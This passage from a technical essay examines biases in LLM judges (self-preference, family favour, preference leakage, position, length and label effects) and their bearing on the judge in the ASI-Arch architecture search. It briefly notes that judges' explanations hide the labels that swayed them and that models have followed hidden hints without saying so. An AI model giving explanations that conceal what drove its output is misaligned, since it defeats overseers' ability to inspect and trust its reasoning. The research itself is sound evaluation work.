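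One search per version would not be enough, because repeated searches give different results. If the finalists' average accuracy at large scale varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points between two versions would require about 6 searches of each. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would require about 17 of each. At roughly 700 GPU hours per search of 120 experiments, the searches needed before any large-scale training would take about 8,000 GPU hours for the larger difference and about 23,000 for the smaller, slightly more than the 20,000 or so that the whole ASI-Arch project used.

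The comparison should use benchmarks that played no part in the search. It should compare the models at equal training time as well as at equal numbers of tokens, so that slow designs don't get extra computation. It should also record speed, memory use and blind expert ratings of simplicity and novelty. A judge might lead the search to simpler designs without changing accuracy. That would justify its use by people who value simplicity, but not as a predictor of performance.

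## Do judges favour their own style and their own model family?

In both of ASI-Arch's later reruns, a single LLM wrote the candidates and presumably scored them too. This could bias the scores. Research since 2024 suggests that many LLMs judge their own work differently from others' work, although the effect varies more between models than the early results implied. The judges in this research read answers, summaries and stories, not model designs.

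### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether LLMs prefer their own text because they can recognise it. The LLM judges compared summaries of news articles. Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 distinguished their own output from that of people and other models more often than chance. Recognition here requires only that the model sort the texts correctly, not that it be self-aware.

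Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned LLMs to make them better or worse at recognising their own summaries. After 500 training examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear. This is better evidence than a correlation between existing models, which could reflect their size. It is still not conclusive, because training a model to notice its own style may also change how much weight it gives to style.

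An LLM could also favour its own text without recognising it. It writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity under the same model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a strong self-preference in GPT-4 and found that LLMs tend to give higher marks to predictable text, whoever wrote it.

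Shared mistakes are another possible cause. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a judge marking an answer has to work out its own answer and compare the two. If a model wrongly identifies a story's hero as a doctor when answering, it will also mark "doctor" as correct when judging.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Disguising the author should stop a preference that comes from recognition. A preference for familiar text would extend to other models with a similar style, so the judge would have to be a model with a different style. Rewording an answer would not remove mistakes that the judge shares with the model it is judging, and these can be found only by using a judge with different beliefs or a measurement.

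### Separating favour from quality

A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply be right, because strong models write better answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make the problem precise. Let a be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, g the share of those wins that the judge awards to itself, and h the share of its deserved losses that it also awards to itself. The amount by which it overstates its win rate is

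bias = (1 − a) · h − a · (1 − g)

Suppose a model's answers are better in 80 of 100 comparisons. As the judge, the model chooses its own answer in 76 of those 80 and in 12 of the other 20. It reports a win rate of 88%, which is 8 points too high, because it wrongly chose its own answer 12 times and wrongly rejected it 4 times. If it had wrongly rejected its own answer 12 times, the errors would have cancelled and the win rate would have been correct. But it would still have chosen its own answer in 60% of the cases where that answer was worse. That percentage is h, so h measures harmful favour better than the win rate does.

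Calculating h requires knowing which answer was better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gold judgments, which are verdicts from other LLMs with no connection to the models under test. The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the majority decided. If a judge gives its own answers a win rate of 70% and the gold judges give them 58%, the bias is 12 percentage points. This method works for open-ended questions and costs little, but if all LLMs overrate a certain style, the gold judges will make the same error and the comparison can't detect it.

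*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using mathematics, code and factual questions, where answers can be checked with a program or an answer key. It found that stronger models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. The exception is when a strong model is wrong. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Llama 3.2 3B favoured its own answer in 18.7% of the 210 cases where it was wrong. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was wrong in only 58 cases but favoured its own answer in 65.4% of them. The small model therefore wrongly favoured itself about 39 times and the large one about 38 times, so the large model's greater knowledge hardly reduced the total. In the Qwen family, however, the total fell from about 93 for the 3B model to 31 for the 72B one.

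Where people have also scored the answers, a statistical model can separate self-preference from general leniency. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier work for assuming that LLMs and people use a rating scale in the same way. If a judge scores its own answers 1.5 points higher than people do on average (8.0 against 6.5), and other models' answers 1.2 points higher (7.5 against 6.3), then 1.2 points are general leniency and only 0.3 are self-preference. Their method adjusts for the quality of each answer using labels from a third party. It does not separate deserved from undeserved credit for a judge's own answers, which Roytburg and colleagues regard as its main weakness.

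*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) also uses human votes for comparison, and reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This is a relative increase, so if people preferred a model's responses in 30% of comparisons, the model itself would prefer them in 51%. Human votes are a fair standard for which answer people like, but when a judge notices an error that voters miss, the resulting disagreement isn't bias.

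### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for answer quality as far as they could. Twenty LLMs answered the same 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both explained how to clean a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

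Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. As a baseline, the same judge compared pairs of equally good answers by other models, one of which was designated the target. A judge that doesn't favour its own answers should pick them about as often as it picks the targets.

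| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target (baseline) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Self-preference is therefore not universal among LLM judges, and a search that uses its own model as the judge could score its candidates too low as well as too high. A result for one version of a model is also weak evidence about the next. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was close to neutral, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points.

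The baseline also shows why a difference of zero isn't always a good sign. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. LongCat was consistent on roughly 87% of pairs, but Llama 3.2 3B was consistent on just over 1%, so Llama appears neutral only because it almost never gave the same verdict twice.

Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of a judge's inconsistent verdicts. It does not remove the effect of the judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In the baseline, the longer answer is the target as often as the shorter one, so the effect of such a taste cancels out and there is nothing to subtract. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself. The method measures whether a judge prefers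 its own answers to others of equal quality, but not why.

The quality scores are also less exact than the 0.25 limit suggests. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. Three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, and their grouping agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Errors of this size could explain a difference of a few points, but they could hardly explain a 30-point difference in one direction unless both scoring models consistently miss strengths in LongCat's answers.

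Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the prompt. They had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average. If LongCat's bias fell by that percentage, it would still have a bias of about 21 points.

### A correction for hard questions

Roytburg and colleagues raise a different objection to the earlier findings. A judge can favour its own wrong answer only on questions it got wrong, which are mostly hard for it. It may be guessing when it judges them, in which case it will choose its own wrong answer fairly often even if it has no bias towards its own answers.

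To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to compare it with the same opponent's answer. If the judge chooses the other model's wrong answer as often as its own, it is a poor judge of that question but not a biased one. They repeated four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the published rates and differences.

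| Judge and task | Chooses its own wrong or worse answer | Chooses another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, exam questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 points |
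| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |

After the correction, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and the measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average. On the news summaries, which had provided the original evidence, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both showed the opposite of self-preference, choosing other models' inferior summaries more often than their own inferior ones.

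The judges behind this average differed widely. Some were harder on themselves than on others, and several still favoured themselves by about 20 points. The 51% also depends on how many wrong answers each judge supplied, so a finding that lost its significance does not always mean that the judge was unbiased. Qwen2.5 7B still favoured itself by 9.4 points in mathematics, but with only 29 wrong answers this fell just short of significance. Llama 3.1 8B still favoured itself by only 3.1 points in translation, which was significant because it had 690 wrong answers.

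Judges were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another model's, which supports the view that difficulty causes much of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's own answer. The results were similar, though noisier, so shared mistakes are unlikely to explain all of the remaining self-preference. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict had reduced self-preference in the work of Chen, Wei and colleagues, but here it gave mixed results and made several Qwen judges worse.

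The correction may remove too much. Most of the models came from a few families, so some of the replacement answers probably came from models in the judge's own family. If a judge favours its whole family, it will favour those answers too, and the subtraction will hide that preference.

### Favour for the whole family

Family preference is hard to measure because models in a judge's own family may write better or worse answers than other models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the obvious method can fail. That method compares the share of available wins a judge gives its own family with the average share it gives the others. In the study, judges from four families made 9,312 judgements comparing answers from all four, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% of the available wins and the other families an average of 46.0%,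 an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it appeared to have no bias.

But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Family preference |
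|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Qwen and Yi show the same bias. It averages 6.7 points across the four families, which is large compared with the gaps on public leaderboards. Neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, were typically about one point apart. The true bias may be larger, because the judges reversed more than half of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties. On the remaining pairs the bias was 21.1 points, although the researchers warn that these pairs are not a representative sample.

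They also added human verdicts to the analysis to test whether quality explains the result. In the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed and all four judges had given a usable verdict, the effect did not shrink. Familiarity explained more of the effect. The judges' average loss was 0.69 per token on text from their own family and 1.38 on text from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4), and adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good writing may be both easier to predict and more deserving of a win. A better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

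The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLMs ranked eight answers to medical questions, and judges placed their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. But one of those two answers was the judge's own, so a judge that moved its own answer up by 2.54 positions and treated the other fairly would produce the same average. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the prompt contained no marking criteria, so the criteria were not the cause.

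*CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, found that Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference for any of the three models whose answers it examined, with estimates between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations. Han and Kim found that judges prefer some providers to others, while the evaluation project LLMEval-Fair reported no family bias.

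These results can all be right, since the judges, tasks and rating methods differ. Applying an explicit safety rule probably leaves less room for taste than choosing between two good essays. A judge's preference for its own model family therefore has to be measured again for a new task.

### Preferences that pass through training data

A model can also resemble the judge because it learned from the judge's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the LLM that generates training data is closely related to the judge. A model trained on that data picks up the generating LLM's style, and the judge then rewards that style. They found this bias across several LLMs and benchmarks, and describe it as harder to detect than previously known biases.

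One reason is that a model's name doesn't show which model generated its training data. Someone comparing a Llama model with a Mistral model might choose GPT-4 as a neutral judge, unaware that GPT-4 had written the Llama model's fine-tuning examples. Checking for family preference wouldn't help, because neither candidate belongs to the judge's family. They would need to know where the training data came from, which developers often don't publish.

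Preference leakage matters less for ASI-Arch's fitness score, because the judge rates the models' designs rather than their output, and all the candidates are trained on the same text. It would matter more in a search that ranked models by having an LLM judge their answers, especially if some had been trained on text from that LLM or a related model.

### Hiding the author

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising the text should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this with questions about long stories. *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) gives an example from "The Starbusters", a science fiction story in which a ship must navigate an alien cosmos. One answer is that the crew could calculate the route, and the other is that they could see alien stars. The judge reads two models' answers and picks the better one, and the known correct option shows whether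 it was right.

Mahbub and Feng found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But it returned when they removed most of the stylistic differences between the two answers.

Shared mistakes are a likely explanation. Swapping in a few synonyms makes a text less recognisable and predictable, but leaves enough differences in style to influence the judge. Once both answers are in the same neutral style, the judge has little left to compare except their claims. If it originally concluded that the crew calculated the route, it will probably do so again and choose the answer that agrees. Part of the early improvement may also not be real, because a badly chosen synonym makes an answer clumsier and the judge may mark it down for that.

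Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment with their correction. Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers in 35.3% of cases and other models' wrong answers in 28.8%. But Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own. Hiding the author would not help those two judges on this task, because they don't favour their own answers and would still find the questions difficult.

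A search team could disguise its candidates quite thoroughly by using a program to delete comments, rename variables and standardise the formatting, and by withholding the Researcher's written motivation. But the idea behind each design would remain, so an LLM biased towards extra routers would still tend to propose them and then approve of them.

### A constant favour in architecture search

Applying these findings to architecture search is an inference. In the simplest case, one LLM writes all the candidates and also judges them. If it scores every candidate one point too high, their order doesn't change, so the search picks the same parents as it would with a fair judge.

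A judge that favours its own work gives that work an advantage over a design by people. ASI-Arch fixes DeltaNet's judge score at 5, so an extra point for every candidate raises them all relative to DeltaNet. With the slope of k = 20 assumed earlier, one point affects fitness as much as a 2.3% change in loss around DeltaNet's level. If the gate requires a candidate to exceed DeltaNet's fitness, one with equal benchmark results and a loss up to 2.3% worse could pass because of the extra point alone. A judge that is too hard on its own work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, would instead reject candidates that deserve to pass.

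Fixed anchors may limit the problem by giving the judge something to compare each candidate with. But they can't reveal it, because DeltaNet's score is fixed at 5, whatever the judge would have given it. Removing the judge's score from the gate would solve this part of the problem, and the score could still help choose parents.

Even among the candidates, the favour cancels out only if it raises every score equally. A judge that favours them all by one point still can't score above 10, so two designs that deserve 8 and 10 would get 9 and 10, which halves the gap between them. Some candidates are also more familiar to the judge than others. If judges prefer predictable code, as they seem to prefer predictable prose, they will favour conventional designs, although ASI-Arch uses the judge partly to reward novelty.

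A judge's bias towards its own designs is a larger problem when several LLMs write the candidates in a search. Suppose two LLMs each write half of the designs, the designs are equally good, and the scores within each half follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If one of the LLMs is also the judge and favours its own designs by half a point, about 71% of the top tenth by judge score will be its own. A composite fitness score that includes loss and benchmark results would reduce that share, but later rounds would still start from a pool that over-represents one LLM's ideas.

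The method of Awuni and colleagues suggests a check for whether judges favour their own work, which needs only some extra judging. Two LLMs, A and B, write designs, and both score all of them. Suppose A gives its own designs an average of 7.4 and B's designs 6.8, while B gives A's designs 6.9 and its own 7.1. A puts its own designs 0.6 points ahead of B's, and B puts A's designs 0.2 points behind its own. The two judges differ by 0.8 points, so on average each favours its own designs by 0.4 points. The calculation doesn't require knowing which designs are better.

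It would not detect a preference that both LLMs share, such as favouring code written by any LLM over code written by people. That preference matters most at a gate based on DeltaNet. To test for it, the team would need designs by people and by LLMs with nearly equal loss and benchmark results, all in the same code format and with their names removed. If the judge consistently scored the LLMs' designs higher, larger training runs could show whether those designs deserved the higher scores. Famous designs such as Mamba2 would be poor choices for this test, because an LLM has probably read enough about them to recognise their code.

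## Do judges lean toward a candidate because of how it is presented?

Presentation can also sway a judge, regardless of who wrote the candidate. The same answer may come first or second, be long or short, carry a label such as "written by an expert", or be worded more confidently. To test whether one of these features matters, researchers change only that feature and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change on a second reading anyway, so researchers also need to measure how often verdicts change when the input stays the same.

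### Position and repeat consistency

A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent but useless. Given 100 pairs five times each, it repeats every verdict, but when the answers swap places, it prefers the other answer in all 100 pairs. It is right 50 times if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, and 100 times if the dataset always lists the better answer first.

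Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) note in *Reliability without Validity* that one standard way of loading RewardBench, a set of good and bad answers, always puts the good answer first. They randomised the order before testing their 21 judges on it.

They measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, so a neutral judge scores 0 and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. They also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs labelled for correctness rather than preference. The table shows how consistent the repeated verdicts were on MT-Bench, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Cohen's kappa and uses the same scale but can compare more than two sets of verdicts.

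| Judge | Repeat consistency | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

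Qwen 3 8B has the highest repeat consistency of the 17 judges and the largest position bias of all 21. MiniMax M2.7 changes almost as many verdicts when the answers swap places, but its changes go in both directions, so they are mostly noise. Repeated verdicts would therefore help MiniMax but not Qwen.

Norman and colleagues report that in earlier studies, swapping the order of the candidates changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their own tests, it changed an average of about 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Newer judges are not reliably better. GPT-5.4 has a larger position bias (0.083) than GPT-4o (0.045), which is almost two years older, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) has a far larger one than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002). The researchers switched off or reduced the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, and the results might differ with it on.

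The ranking of the judges by bias is more trustworthy than the exact bias values. When a judge sees a pair in both orders, the first position wins once if the verdict stays the same and at most twice if it changes. Without ties, the bias can therefore be at most half the share of changed verdicts. This limit is 0.095 for Qwen 3 8B, but the published bias is twice that. The two statistics must come from different sets of verdicts or treat ties differently.

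You can't detect a judge's position bias from how often it agrees with people either, at least on easy pairs. Leaving out ties, Qwen 3 8B matches the human verdict on 81.0% of MT-Bench pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased judge, does so on 82.9%. The gap is much wider on JudgeBench, where they score 64.5% and 83.8%. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

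Norman and colleagues also report that agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Most of the gap probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but if chance agreement were one third, as they assume, its kappa would be 0.77.

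The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, which is the right result for a judge with no information. But this doubles the number of judgements and turns many close comparisons into ties. On JudgeBench, more than a third of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts would become ties. Swapping the order also doesn't correct for bias toward features that stay with an answer, such as its length or a label.

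Norman and colleagues recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge that is highly consistent when asked the same question again. That limit is loose for a search. A bias of 0.10 means the first answer wins 60% of the time overall. If the judge is neutral on the easy half of the pairs, the first answer wins 70% of the time in the close half.

### Length

One test for length bias is to pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and see whether it wins more often. Another is to measure how strongly a judge's verdicts correlate with the difference in length between existing answers. Norman and colleagues used the second test and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with research from around 2023, in which style and length accounted for 20–40% of the variation in verdicts.

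The two figures are on different scales. A 20–40% share of the variation corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.63, while a correlation of 0.011 accounts for about 0.01% of the variation. The fall is even larger than it looks, if the two measures are comparable at all. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so none of the 21 values is distinguishable from zero.

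A zero correlation doesn't rule out length bias, because this test doesn't hold quality constant. If better answers also tend to be longer, a fair judge would show a positive correlation, and a value near zero could reflect a preference for short answers. Comparing judgements of the same answers with and without padding would settle this. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions for comparing pairs, and they warn against assuming that length bias has disappeared under others.

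When a judge does favour long answers, a regression can estimate what the win rate would be at equal length. AlpacaEval, which ranks chat models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, added such a correction in 2024. In a simplified form, the regression is

ln[P(win) / (1 − P(win))] = θ + γ · d

where θ is the model's advantage, d is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and γ is the effect of length on the judge. Setting d to zero gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a model's answers are always one unit longer than the baseline's. If θ is 0, the model wins 62% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

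The lengths have to vary, because if a model's answers were always exactly one unit longer, the regression could not separate θ from γ without data from other models. Style control, which Chatbot Arena applies to its human votes, works the same way but adds features such as headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model. A candidate's score then reflects only the wins that its formatting doesn't explain.

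Both corrections assume that the feature itself has no value. A longer answer may win because it contains a step that the shorter one leaves out, and the regression can't distinguish this from padding. A length correction can therefore make a ranking worse, as in the dataset where the trusted ranking also favoured longer answers. The problem would be greater for model designs, because long code is often complex and ASI-Arch's judge is supposed to take complexity into account. Controlling for code length would remove part of the judgement that the designers want.

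### Labels for source, date and status

Labels are easier to test than length because researchers can change them without changing the text. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) had six LLMs from 2024 and 2025 compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave each text an invented label, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. A second run swapped the labels but kept the texts in the same order.

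They measure the change in how often the judge picks the first text. If it picks the first text in 65 of 100 pairs when that text has the newer date and in 35 when it has the older one, the shift is 30 points, so at least 30 verdicts changed. The true number is higher if some verdicts changed in the opposite direction, because opposite changes cancel out in the shift. The table gives the shifts for the stories.

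| Judge | Towards 2025 over 1950 | Towards "human" over "LLM" | Towards "educated" over "uneducated" | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |

With 100 pairs per test, a shift of a few points may be due to chance, but one of 30 or more is not. Labels for the author's gender produced shifts of 6 points or less, with no consistent direction, and labels for ethnicity produced shifts of 8 or less. The judges therefore react mainly to labels that suggest a text is better.

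Labels that signal authority have the same effect. On factual questions, GPT-4o shifted by 7 points towards a human author over an unknown source, and by 18 points towards a human expert, even though it had the full text to judge. The average shift across all labels was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual questions (18). Yet the labels are easier to defend as evidence on factual questions, where experts are more often right and an answer from 1950 may be out of date, than on stories, whose quality has little to do with their date.

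The judges' explanations were a poor guide to which labels affected their verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points depending on the date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although ethnicity shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

The reply format may be part of the reason. The judge gave its choice before its reason, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. Asking for the reasoning first might help, although Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed a hidden hint without mentioning it, even in their step-by-step reasoning. So the fuller justifications that ASI-Arch's designers wanted from their judge may not show what produced the score.

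### Confident wording and "improved" versions

Marioriyad and colleagues changed labels but not the wording of the texts, so their results don't show how much confident prose affects a judge. One could test this by replacing "this gate may help the model on long texts" with "this gate helps the model on long texts", leaving the code alone and comparing the verdicts. The result would be harder to interpret than that of a label swap, because the second sentence also makes a stronger claim. Some extra credit may be fair if the judge is given measurements that support the claim, but if it is given only the code, the extra credit comes from the wording.

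A judge might also favor an answer because it is described as a refinement of an earlier one. Researchers can test this by labeling one answer the original and the other the revised version, then swapping the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues did not test this pair of labels, and their result for dates is only a loose guide. A judge that prefers recent texts might also prefer revised ones, but revision, unlike a date, implies that someone has corrected mistakes.

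Almost every candidate in an architecture search is a revision of a parent, so a judge's preference for revisions would change their ranking mainly if some descriptions stressed the improvement more than others. This is an inference, since nobody has published a test of it on model designs.

### Scoring one candidate or comparing two

The studies by Norman and Marioriyad both had judges compare two texts, whereas ASI-Arch's judge gives each candidate its own score. Position bias between two candidates therefore can't arise, although the order in which the prompt lists the code, the baselines and the results could still matter. Labels might also affect a single score less than a comparison. Marioriyad's judges had to choose one text even when the two were equally good, and a label can easily determine that choice.

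Single scores have their own problems. A lenient judge scores everything too high, which squeezes the best candidates together at the top of the scale. Scores can also bunch because the scale has few values. If a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, at least 178 of ASI-Arch's 1,773 candidates must share a score. If nearly all of them get 7 or 8, the judge separates few candidates, and a small random difference decides whether a borderline design gets a 7 or an 8.

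According to earlier work cited by Norman and colleagues, judges give the same verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Scores can be made finer by weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigns it. For example, a 60% probability of 7 and a 40% probability of 8 give a score of 7.4. Most of the providers in Norman's study don't make these probabilities available, so the remaining option is to average repeated scores.

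A judge that scores one candidate at a time also has to apply the same standard in every prompt. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30*, Thomas (2026) describes a small case in which GPT-5.1 may not have done so. It scored the answers of several small models, and the scores didn't follow the models' losses. The model with a loss of 3.944 scored 16.01, while one with a loss of 4.167 scored 16.86. Thomas suspects that the judge was inconsistent between models. That is possible, but the models were also trained on different text, which could make one better at following instructions despite its higher loss.

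Anchors such as ASI-Arch's fixed scores for two baselines give the judge a common standard, but they also determine how much its scores affect the ranking. Suppose a candidate lies halfway between two anchors in quality. With the anchors at 5 and 10, it gets 7.5, which is 2.5 points above the lower anchor. With the anchors at 5 and 7, it gets 6, which is only 1 point above, although the judge's opinion of it hasn't changed. In a composite fitness score, moving the upper anchor from 10 to 7 would cut the judge's influence by 60%, even though its formal weight remained one third. Designers can check for this by scoring the same candidates with different anchors and seeing whether the same ones reach the top ten.

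Comparing two candidates directly avoids problems with leniency and anchors, since the judge only has to choose the better one. But it introduces position bias and requires many more judgements. A compromise is to score all candidates separately, then compare only those near a cut-off, presenting each pair in both orders.

### Rubrics and hidden descriptions

A rubric defines each score, which should leave the judge less room for impressions. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends detailed scoring guidelines, examples of passes and failures, a separate prompt for each criterion, and a written rationale before the label. Separate prompts make sense for judging designs, because an attractive idea can then raise the novelty score without also raising the efficiency score. The guide doesn't measure how much this helps, and a rubric can't remove every bias. A judge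 that favours texts by educated authors can still decide that they meet the clarity criterion. LLM judges have also given high scores to answers with no real content.

A more direct remedy is to withhold information that should not affect the judgement. In the research pipeline that AutoResearch's *Judge* describes, the judge receives only the work and the criteria, with no memory of earlier evaluations and no account of how the work was produced. This prevents labels, revision history or an author's sales pitch outside the work from influencing the judgement. It doesn't remove persuasive language inside the work, such as a code comment that calls a component essential.

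A judge that doesn't see the description can't tell whether the code does what its author intended. Using two prompts would solve this. In one, the judge would see the description and assess only whether the code matches it. In the other, it would see the code alone and assess its complexity or elegance.

### Motivations in ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch's setup encourages persuasive descriptions. Under its published prompt, the agent that writes candidates must justify the improvements it expects. A second prompt, for proposals too similar to earlier ones, requires a motivation that explains "novel principles and breakthrough potential". The agent writes these descriptions before any training run, so they contain predictions rather than results. Candidates also get names meant to reflect their main innovation, such as AdaptiveEntropyRouter.

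The prompts for the code checker, the debugger and the Analyst all include the motivation, but it is only an inference that the judge reads it too. It is a second inference, from experiments on labels and answers, that a persuasive motivation would then raise the score. The Analyst is explicitly told to look for gaps between the motivation and the results, and a judge with similar instructions could instead mark down a design whose results fall short of its motivation.

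The designers could test this by scoring 50 of their saved designs with the original motivation, with a plain description of the same mechanism, and with no description, leaving the code and results unchanged. If repeated scores for one design have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, scoring each version of each design five times would be enough to detect an average shift of about 0.12 points across those 50 designs. The differences between designs matter more than the average, because the search selects for boasting if the more boastful motivations add a full point and the others add nothing.

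### Counting the results twice

The judge's access to results is better documented, since Xu and colleagues state that its scoring takes them into account. It is unknown how strongly the results influence the score, and therefore how far they are counted twice.

A simple model shows the effect. Let M be the average of the two measured terms and O the judge's opinion of the design itself, both on the scale from 0 to 1. If a share w of the judge's score repeats the measurements and the rest reflects O, then

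fitness = [(2 + w)/3] · M + [(1 − w)/3] · O

With w = 0, the judge's opinion has its intended weight of one third. With w = 0.5, its weight falls to one sixth, and the measurements make up the other five sixths. With w = 1, its weight is zero, and the search would produce the same ranking without the judge.

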